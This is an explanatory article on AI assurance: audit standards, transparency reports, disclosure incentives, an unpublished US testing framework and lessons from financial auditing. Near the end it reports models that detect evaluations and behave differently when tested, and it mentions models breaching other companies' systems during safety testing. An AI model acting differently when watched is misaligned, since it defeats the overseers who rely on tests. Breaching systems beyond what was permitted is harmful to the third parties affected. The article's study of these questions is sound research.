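# AI assurance reporting: transparency reports, independent audits and the credibility of public assurance statements

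## The parts of an assurance statement

AI assurance reporting is the practice of publishing claims about the safety, security or fairness of AI systems, along with the evidence for them and the findings of any outside checks. Assurance here means justified confidence in a claim, or in a company's adherence to a standard, among people who cannot check for themselves. Much of the reporting comes from developers, who release new models with system cards describing their abilities, tests and limits. Outside checking is newer. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

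The announcements that follow such audits may well resemble this invented one: "An independent firm has confirmed that Model X is safe to release." A reader can't tell which firm did the audit, who paid it, or whether it tested the version of Model X now on sale or an earlier one. "Confirmed" could mean anything from an afternoon reviewing slides to three months examining the model's internals. "Safe" is also unclear, since a model that is hard to misuse might still be easy to steal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, sorts the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, poor information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

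### The five elements, filled in for Model X

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts. Under the general framework issued with it, an assurance engagement has five elements: a relationship among three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

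The parties are whoever is responsible for the thing under examination, the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users, who will act on the result. For Model X, the responsible party is the developer and the practitioner is the firm. The announcement has no specific intended users. Under the IAASB's rules, the practitioner can be neither the responsible party nor a user, and the developer can be one of the users but not the only one. The other user can belong to the same company. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, treats a company's management and its board as separate parties when the board wants a check on operations that management runs. Suppose the firm writes for the developer's board and for businesses that plan to build products on Model X.

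The IAASB distinguishes the thing being measured, such as a company's financial position, from the information that results from measuring it, such as the financial statements. For Model X, the thing being measured is how the model behaves, and the information is the developer's safety report. The job is an attestation engagement if the developer runs the tests and the firm checks the report, and a direct engagement if the firm does the measuring itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), similarly distinguishes outside checks that confirm the developer's own tests from those that use methods the assessor chooses.

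"Safe to release" also includes a forecast. When practitioners examine a process, the IAASB ordinarily limits their conclusion to the period they examined, and they give no opinion on whether the process will keep working. The claim therefore has to be narrower, for example that Model X, version 2.1, with the safeguards in force on 1 November 2026, gives untrained people no significant help towards a biological weapon.

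"Significant", like "safe", has to be measured against criteria. The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. They must be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would get reasonably similar answers. Readers must also be able to see them. The choice of criteria can change the answer. In the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases. Suppose the developer of Model X has published a threshold. In a controlled trial on harmless stand-in tasks, people without laboratory training who use the model may complete at most 10% more of the steps than people who have only a search engine. Because the threshold is published, readers can object that 10% is the wrong limit, or a biologist can object that the stand-in tasks are too easy.

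Evidence is whatever the practitioner uses to reach a conclusion. The IAASB judges it by quantity and quality, and warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. As a rough guide, with exceptions, evidence is more reliable when it comes from outside the company, when practitioners observe something directly rather than hear about it, and when it was recorded at the time rather than recalled later. If the developer's head of safety says in an interview that the trial went well, that is weak evidence. The trial's logs are stronger, and the firm could get stronger evidence still by re-marking a sample of the participants' answers or repeating part of the trial. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who repeat tests mostly pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and they often struggle to get a near-identical model and full records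 of the original procedure.

The last element is the written report, with a date, a signature, a summary of the work and a conclusion. For Model X it might read:

> *To the board of the developer and to businesses building on Model X.* The developer states that Model X, version 2.1, with the safeguards in force on 1 November 2026, stays below the biological-misuse threshold in its published safety framework. The developer answers for that statement and we answer for our conclusion. The developer paid our fee; we have no other business with it. Between 2 and 20 November we read the trial's protocol and logs, interviewed four members of staff and re-marked 60 of the 300 answers. We did not examine cyber-attacks, theft of the model or any later version. This work was less extensive than an opinion would require, and the assurance it gives is substantially lower. On the basis of it, nothing has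 come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer's statement is materially wrong. *Named firm, 24 November 2026.*

The new statement covers much less. But a business worried about cyber-attacks can see that the report is no use to it, and anyone who knows that the developer now sells version 2.2 can see that the conclusion no longer applies to the product. Brundage and colleagues call such assumptions validity conditions, and want findings to lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds.

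The report also separates the claim (the developer's statement), the evidence (logs, interviews, re-marked answers) and the conclusion (the firm's last sentence). Readers can easily confuse these. For example, LRQA, an assurance firm, took part in a pilot on a voice agent from Krew, which supplies AI agents to the financial industry. Another company, Coval, simulated the agent's behaviour, and LRQA's announcement prominently reports 5,000 simulations with error rates in single-digit basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent, so the rate is below 0.1%, or at most four failures in 5,000 runs if each run could fail only once. This result is evidence, and whether four failures is few depends on what the agent got wrong and what standard applies when software talks to people about their money. LRQA itself did a limited-assurance review of how Krew governs its AI. A reader who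 took LRQA's assurance to cover Coval's error rate would be applying a conclusion about governance to evidence about the agent's behaviour.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The final sentence of the Model X report uses the negative form, which accountants use for limited assurance. In this form, the practitioner reports whether they found any problems. If the firm had done more work, it could have used the positive form for reasonable assurance: "In our opinion, the developer's statement is, in all material respects, fairly stated." An error or omission is material if it could change a reader's decision.

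For limited assurance, the practitioner identifies the areas where a material error is likely, often relies on questioning staff and checking whether the figures look plausible, examines fewer items, and investigates further if something looks wrong. Reasonable assurance requires a fuller assessment of the risks and procedures that respond to them, which may include tests of the company's controls. For Model X, that might mean repeating the trial with new participants, trying to get around the safeguards, and checking that the version in the trial is the version on sale. Limited assurance involves less work, but the IAASB applies the same criteria and the same threshold for a material error at both levels.

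Limited assurance covers a wide range, from a level of confidence "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. Practitioners ordinarily cannot quantify where in that range their confidence falls, so readers learn more from the list of procedures than from the label. This is particularly important in AI testing, where it is tempting to treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the common flaws in safety arguments. A firm that tries and fails to misuse a model for three days has not shown that a longer attempt would fail.

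Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty too. Practitioners test samples, rely on evidence that is often persuasive rather than conclusive, and use judgement throughout. The IAASB uses the term "engagement risk" for the remaining risk that the practitioner reaches the wrong conclusion about a statement that is materially wrong. Part of this risk exists before the audit, because the subject is prone to error or the company's own checks are poor. The rest is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss the error. Nobody yet understands the risks of a new AI model well, so the auditor's procedures have more errors to catch. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for such work, with four AI Assurance Levels that range from a few weeks of testing to continuous verification against deception.

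If the developer refuses to hand over the trial logs, a firm that had agreed to give reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance, because the IAASB does not accept missing evidence as a reason for the change. If the gap could be material, the firm must qualify its conclusion with an "except for", disclaim any conclusion or, in some cases, withdraw. An adverse conclusion is for cases where the firm has the evidence and the statement is wrong. DSSG, a group that applies data science to social problems, has written a report template for AI that also has a separate outcome for missing evidence. The lowest of its four ratings is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", one step below a failure to meet baseline industry expectations.

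### Who checks, and what to call the check

BSI, the British standards body, publishes ISO/IEC 17000, a general vocabulary for this field. Under this standard, the supplier (first party), the customer (second party) or someone outside the sale (third party) may carry out an assessment.

KPMG (2026) is an example of self-assessment. Its Australian firm scored what appears to be one of its own AI tools, and marked it down on safety for having no automatic fail-safe and on reliability for occasional hallucinations. It didn't score data integrity because it had no access to the data sets behind another company's model. The assessment was candid, but the firm still chose the scale for scoring its own tool. A customer assessment would be a bank running its own tests on Krew's voice agent before signing a contract. The bank would have good reason to be strict, but the next bank would have to repeat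 the work, and many buyers lack the expertise to do it. For third-party assessment, Brundage and colleagues point to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, government bodies whose pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. They say that companies know their own systems but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict often have too little access to judge the risk.

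Four more terms describe kinds of check. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures a property of an AI system or of the organisation running it, such as Coval's simulations. *Verification* determines whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An *audit* is a systematic examination by a qualified party, against stated criteria, that ends in a conclusion others may rely on. LRQA's review of Krew's governance is a modest example. *Certification* is a formal finding that a system or organisation meets a published standard. The leading example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the management systems that organisations use to govern their AI. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, is developing a scheme to check the certifiers. Because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, the developer of Model X could hold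 one even if the model failed its biology threshold.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the definitions allow. *AI Assessments*, a 2025 policy paper by the accountancy body ACCA and the firm EY, groups technical, governance and compliance checks with assurance and audits under one heading. The Frontier Model Forum counts hiring outside experts to design a specialised test or add staff in a busy period as "third-party assessment", though it acknowledges that this work is less about evaluating safety claims. Under the IAASB's definitions, such work looks more like consulting. Practitioners who report on it should not misuse the words "assurance", "audit" or "review". A mention of "external experts" in a system card is therefore not enough to show that anyone reached a conclusion.

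### Who relies on the statement, and for what

Customers decide whether to buy a system and what to let it do. Brundage and colleagues expect a shared audit to save companies and government agencies from each having to investigate a system themselves, and to help a buyer show that it took reasonable care if harm follows. Insurers decide whether to cover AI risks and at what price. Some exclude AI-related harm altogether, and an audit could give them data for underwriting. Investors decide whether to invest and on what terms. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 share offering, which warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An investor reading that would want to know how well the company controls its models.

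Regulators decide whether a company has complied with the law and what to investigate further, and they may require an assurance report for a specific purpose. Boards decide whether to approve a release, delay it or pay for better safeguards. The White House accord of September 2026, which Duball notes has no enforcement mechanism, calls for an independent board-level committee to review reports on the company's controls. Stan reports that the six companies aim to hold such a meeting by 31 January 2027. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that a company's internal auditors can also give the board and regulators assurance about its controls against catastrophic risks, if the company designs their role carefully.

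Members of the public, who decide whether to use a product and whether to press for stricter rules, are the hardest readers to serve. Brundage and colleagues would let outsiders see a summary or a redacted version and reserve the full report for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. The IAASB lets a practitioner with a very large readership write for the major stakeholders and their common interests, and does not ordinarily consider how an error would affect one particular reader. A sound report on biological misuse would not help a parent decide whether a child should talk to Model X in the evenings.

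## What AI transparency reports are for

A transparency report is a developer's public account of a model, its tests, its risks and its safeguards. Most of what people outside the company can read about a model comes from the developer itself.

The form goes back to a paper that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues posted in 2018 and presented in 2019. They proposed that every trained model come with a "model card", a short document on what the model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. A face-analysis model might score well on average and still fail on darker-skinned women, and the card would require its developer to report results for each group. Later products added filters, search tools and usage rules to the model, and companies began to describe the whole system, as OpenAI did in the system card it published with GPT-4 in March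 2023. Strictly, a model card covers only the model and a system card covers the whole system, but Brundage and colleagues observe that in practice each often includes material that belongs in the other.

From 2023, developers also published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a future model becomes dangerous in a specified way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a promise in OpenAI's framework to publish, for major releases, the scope of its testing, the results for each category of risk it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise this information, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

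### One report, several purposes

People want different things from transparency reports. Users want to know what a model can do and what they may do with it, and developers meet this need fairly well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, and all of them published terms of use, rules on permitted uses and a log of changes to the model.

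Researchers want to check the company's claims, which is harder, so they could do very little with some reports that a customer might find useful. Twelve of the 13 developers published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to rerun the tests. None adequately disclosed how much of the test material was already in the training data.

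Readers also need a common format to compare developers' reports. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, were the only developers to publish what their models cost to build. IBM reported $10 million: $4 million on data processing and $2 million each on trial settings, the final pretraining run and later training. Writer reported $7–8 million, with about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development. An investor can learn the rough size of both bills, but Writer gave no figure for data, so a reader can't tell whether it spent almost nothing on data or counted the money under another heading. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes standardised, machine-readable system cards partly so that readers can compare two systems.

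A published promise also lets outsiders hold a company to account, even before the promised report appears. When Google was late with its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). A promise would be less useful for this purpose if the company could quietly rewrite it, and *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure such undisclosed changes in safety frameworks.

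Regulators want statements they can enforce, and laws such as California's SB 53 now require some. Reports to regulators need not be public. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what developers should disclose about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models they use in-house to automate their own AI research. They expect the list to inform both public system cards and private reports to regulators. A private report may let a regulator act without informing customers.

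Finally, some reports are meant to spread lessons. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described misuse that the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A government or a rival developer can look for the same pattern. A buyer can't use the report to work out how often Anthropic's safeguards fail, because the company can only describe the misuse it caught. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), who discuss the case in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, doubt that a single report can satisfy every reader. Some readers care about the model, others about the system built on it, and others about the corporation.

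### Does disclosure work as its supporters expect?

The case for disclosure depends on four premises: companies know things that outsiders don't, they will report them accurately, readers can interpret the reports, and readers' reactions will change what companies do.

Companies know more about their models than outsiders, who find it very difficult to estimate, for example, what a model cost to build. But the companies' own knowledge has gaps. IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues that they lack information about how much their business customers use their models and for what purposes. A developer that trains on rented computers may have to ask the cloud provider how much energy the training used. Developers also can't report dangerous abilities that their own tests failed to find.

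Transparency reports are weakest on accuracy. Companies have a reason to publish good capability scores, which help sell a model, and to withhold risks, which may end up in a lawsuit. Only four of the 13 developers tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, far fewer than published capability results. A true figure can also mislead. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions by the location-based method, which uses the emissions of the local power grid. By the market-based method, which credits the company for the clean energy it buys, the figure was zero. Meta published both, but publishing only the zero would not have been a lie. Wan and colleagues could not have caught a lie, since they scored what companies disclosed and did not inspect the companies.

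Allison-Hope and Wallace think benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. Specialists also have trouble finding and interpreting disclosures. In the Index, two researchers independently judged whether each disclosure was adequate, and they disagreed in 138 of 1,300 cases. For six companies that submitted no report of their own, the team searched public documents by hand and also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of source. The agent found relevant material that the team had missed on an average of 13 out of 100 indicators per company, and missed material that the team had found on an average of eight.

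Some evidence suggests that readers' reactions matter. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks. However, only four developers are in the first group, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. Companies also clarified or added disclosures after the researchers showed them their draft scores, and the average rose by almost ten points. These results concern what companies publish, and different evidence would be needed to show that a company tested a model more thoroughly, or held one back, because of how people received its report.

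### The unraveling argument

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of an economic argument that companies can be expected to disclose even when no law requires it. Suppose every developer knows its model's safety score, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, customers assume 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then infer that the silent developers score between 0 and 50 and assume 25, so everyone above 25 publishes as well. This "unraveling" continues, halving the assumed score each round, until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

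The argument holds only if customers can tell a true score from a false one. If a developer with a score of 30 can publish an 80 without being caught, customers will stop paying extra for an 80, and a developer that earned an 80 will gain nothing by publishing it.

It also requires that developers have no innocent reason for silence. Suppose half of all developers have no score to publish, perhaps because they never ran the test, and customers can't tell which half. The unraveling now stops at about 41. The silent group contains developers with no score, whose models average 50, and developers hiding scores below 41, so its overall average is about 41. A developer with a score of 30 does better by staying silent, because customers will assume that average. A drawback to publishing has a similar effect. If every developer has a score but publishing it brings legal risks equivalent to losing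 10 points, everyone below 20 stays silent. A developer at exactly 20 would net 10 by publishing, the same score customers would assume if it stayed silent.

A customer can infer little from an AI developer's silence, because developers have many innocent explanations for it. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and ten of them were not included in the Index. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on business customers, although the three highest scorers all have that focus. Copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason not to disclose information about their training data, even if they chose it carefully.

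### What companies disclose, according to the Index

Developers scored an average of 41 out of 100 in the latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025. If the public assumed the worst about anything left undisclosed, and this had pushed developers to disclose it, most would score close to 100.

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release. The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of about May 2025, such as Claude 4, Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models have since replaced all three.

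| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the disclosures | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in transparency. In 2025 the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four landed in the bottom half. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit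 a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one.

Developers disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, scoring an average of 15% of the available points. The next lowest averages were 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact. Ten of the 13 companies gave no key information about the environmental impact of building their models. Policies on acceptable use averaged 69%. Publishing a rule for users is easy, and the rule may help the company in court. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has since looked more closely at what happens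 after release. It reviewed more than 150 documents from or about 13 providers, on matters such as usage and incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

A high score is not a safety rating. A company could earn the points for risk testing by publishing alarming results.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. They invest heavily in computing power and may see the details as a competitive advantage. IBM is a counterexample, since it satisfied all 34 indicators on what goes into a model and is still in business, but it may have had less to lose. Its model cost $10 million, and the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. The objection is weaker for facts that a rival could do little with, such as the name of an outside tester or the carbon emissions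 from training. As concessions, the researchers ask only for a company's five largest sources of each kind of data, and they generally award the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company explains this clearly.

Some details are dangerous to publish. For example, explaining exactly how a developer's filters catch questions about biological weapons helps people get round them. Brundage and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. How much a company has to withhold depends on how detailed the disclosure is. Eight of the 13 developers in the Index described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both cite security as a reason for silence on other indicators. Charnock and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of each category of disclosure about in-house models and consider how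 to reduce the risks. Redaction is the usual remedy, but readers of a redacted report have to trust the company's account of what it removed. An outside auditor who had seen the full text could at least confirm that account.

Disclosure can also penalise candid companies. In August 2026 Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to reveal that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Someone who counted only incidents would rank all three below a developer that had reported none, even if that developer had barely looked for any. If the law puts the same duty on every company, none suffers for going first. Reporting the amount of testing alongside the findings would also help, because readers could then discount a clean record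 based on very few tests. Neither remedy protects a company from being sued over a risk it has admitted.

### The unpublished US testing framework

In 2026 the US government faced the same demand for disclosure. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme covers models with advanced cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which contains the rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the choice of "trusted partners" who get early access.

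The White House completed its AI model evaluation framework by the August deadline and chose not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The next day, staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies were left uninformed.

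In early September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release its framework for testing AI models (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, structure and operating rules. They also argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, which already know the contents. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

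The government has a good reason to classify the benchmarks. Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, concedes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. That reason hardly applies to the framework. Small developers need to know how to find out whether their models are covered and what qualifies a company as a trusted partner, and hackers would gain little from this information.

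Outside experts can check a benchmark even if it stays secret from the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for trusted partners. The public would still not see the benchmark, but it would know that someone other than the NSA had examined it. For now the public sees less than before, because officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing body, to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White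 House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

### Transparency without verification

Even full publication would not be enough to ensure that people trust the companies that deserve it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that openness removes secrecy but may do little about deception, and that people need to be able to judge what others tell them in order to place trust well. A transparency report therefore helps only if a company that doesn't deserve trust could not have published the same one.

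Suppose two developers run the same biological-misuse trial as the developer of Model X, and both report that their model helped participants complete 6% more of the steps, below the 10% limit. One developer counted every participant, but the other left out the ten most successful on the grounds that they "had prior experience", and its report doesn't mention the exclusion. The two reports have the same format and level of detail, and would earn the same points in the Index. Someone outside the companies would have to examine the trial records to find out which report to believe.

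## How an AI audit differs from a financial audit

Financial auditing is an obvious model for checking an AI developer's trial records, because accountants have examined companies' private records for outsiders since the 19th century. According to *Auditing of AI* (2024), financial auditing grew out of shareholders' need to hold the professional managers of large industrial companies to account. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a company's financial statements, and a developer's safety and security measures to internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's books accurate.

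### The steps of a financial audit

Suppose a small listed software company in the US reports a profit of $2 million for 2025. Its auditor doesn't have to choose the criteria, because American companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles, which specify, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. The period has also ended, so nothing the company does in 2026 can change what it sold in 2025. A customer's bankruptcy in January may still show that a debt recorded in December was worth less than it seemed.

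The auditor next decides how large an error would matter. In US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. That definition is too vague to plan an audit around, so *AS 2105*, a standard from the US audit regulator (the PCAOB), requires a specific amount. By a common rule of thumb, the auditor might start from 5% of profit, which is $100,000 in this example. Several smaller errors could add up to that much, so the auditor also sets a smaller limit for each account. Suppose the limit for unpaid customer invoices is $50,000.

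Auditors then assess risk. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of internal controls, they start with the company as a whole and work down to the accounts where a material error is reasonably possible. For each account, they might ask what could go wrong. For example, a salesperson with a bonus at stake might record a January sale in December, so the auditors would look closely at the last invoices of the year.

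The auditor tests the company's controls to find out whether they would catch such an error. If a manager has to approve every invoice, the auditor can check a sample for approvals. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, suggests that an auditor who wants to rely heavily on a control might accept lapses in up to 5% of cases, and one who relies on it less might accept 10% or more. These limits are fairly loose because an invoice that nobody approved can still be correct.

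The auditor also checks the invoices themselves. In the PCAOB's worked example, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 in the 50 selected, and multiplies by 20 to project an overstatement of $60,000. For the software company, that would exceed the $50,000 limit, and the auditor would ask for a correction or do more work. A projection of $10,000 would be well below the limit.

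Finally, the auditor compares the books with outside evidence by asking the bank how much cash the company has on deposit and customers how much they owe. The PCAOB's latest standard on these confirmations took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It makes the auditor responsible for choosing which items to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the replies, because a company that handled the process itself could forge the answers.

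A financial audit ends in one of four opinions. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* covers the unqualified, or clean, opinion, and *AS 3105* covers the other three.

| Opinion | What an accountant concludes | What it might mean for Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The developer's statement on biological misuse is fairly stated |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a specific error or gap | The statement is fair, except for any effect of 20 answers that the developer lost |
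| Adverse | The accounts are not fair | Participants in fact exceeded the 10% limit |
| Disclaimer | The auditor can't give an opinion | The developer withheld the trial logs |

The PCAOB considers the phrase "subject to" too weak for a qualified opinion. If the company itself significantly restricts the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion rather than issue a qualified one.

### Applying the accounting model to AI

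Anyone who proposes to audit AI developers' safety claims the way financial statements are audited assumes that the criteria are agreed, the subject of the audit stays the same, there is outside evidence to compare with the records, the size of errors can be measured, and auditors are liable for negligence.

The most obvious difference between an AI audit and a financial audit is the criteria. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors use regulations, industry best practice and the developer's own safety policies, but accountants would not let a company write its own rule on when to record a sale. Better criteria may come with time, and an audit can be useful before they do. Auditors were checking the accounts of American railroads in the 19th century, decades before the US had official accounting standards.

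An AI auditor may examine a fixed model or a changing product. A saved copy of Model X, version 2.1, is as fixed as a set of accounts, but the product built on it changes as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it, and as people find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Accountants have a milder version of this problem with internal controls, which also change, so they give an opinion as of one date. In March, an investor can still make some use of an opinion about 31 December, but Model X may be on a new version by then.

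A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, describes how this can skew results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less inclined to say that it might be in a test. The altered model was more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Auditors can count how often a model says it might be in a test, but this is only a lower bound on how often it detects one, because it can do so without saying so.

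*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, meaning inclined to act against its developers' intentions. An accountant would call this a disclaimer of opinion. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested.

An invoice stays the same when an auditor looks at it, but the people who write invoices may be more careful during an audit, or hide things. Accountants counter this with unpredictable procedures, which the IAASB's summary of its revised fraud standard, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), lists among the ways to respond to a risk of fraud. AI auditors can similarly make tests look like ordinary work, or study records of real use, where the model has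 no test to detect.

Auditors can check some AI claims against outside evidence. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing power a developer rented, and a customer can confirm that it reported an incident. For the biology trial, probably nobody outside the developer has a matching set of results. The auditor can partly make up for this by repeating the trial, which a financial auditor cannot do with a company's past transactions.

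Incidents missing from the records are harder to find. The PCAOB points out that asking customers about recorded debts won't reveal unrecorded ones. An auditor who suspects omissions has to sample from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents for sales the company never booked. Likewise, an auditor looking for unlogged AI incidents should start from raw usage records or users' complaints, because sampling the developer's incident log won't reveal them.

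Errors are easier to measure in a financial audit than in an AI audit, because they can be added up in dollars. An insult, a deleted file and a working recipe for a nerve agent have no common unit. But accountants rely on judgement more than the 5% rule suggests. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the staff of the SEC, the US markets regulator, considers a company that overstated its profit by 4%. The company and its auditor called the error immaterial because it was below 5%. The staff rejected this reasoning. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or triggers a manager's bonus.

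In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied letters between the SEC and companies that had found errors in their accounts. In most cases, managers considered the error immaterial even though it exceeded the rule's threshold of 5% of earnings, often by a lot.

Under the SEC staff's rule on offsetting errors, if a company materially overstates its revenue, an equal overstatement of its expenses doesn't correct the error, even though the profit is right. The same rule would suit AI audits well. An auditor could refuse to let a model's better medical advice offset its greater help with cyber-attacks.

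Lawsuits and penalties give financial auditors a reason to be careful, although people disagree about how far penalties should go. Peirce (2024), an SEC commissioner, objected to a new US rule under which an auditor could face penalties for contributing to a violation through a single negligent act. A court hearing a case about an AI audit would have few professional standards to help it decide what a competent auditor would have done. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who test models in good faith, but they also want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for a bad audit. They therefore propose protecting only auditors who follow established best practice, which the profession would first have to develop.

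### Rare failures

Suppose the firm that audits Model X also tests whether the model gives dangerous medical advice, and finds no failures in 3,000 trials. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When a test finds no failures, they can estimate this bound by dividing three by the number of trials.

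If people ask Model X a million medical questions a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The real number may be zero, but the test can't rule out anything up to about 1,000. To lower that bound to one a day, the firm would need about three million trials without a failure.

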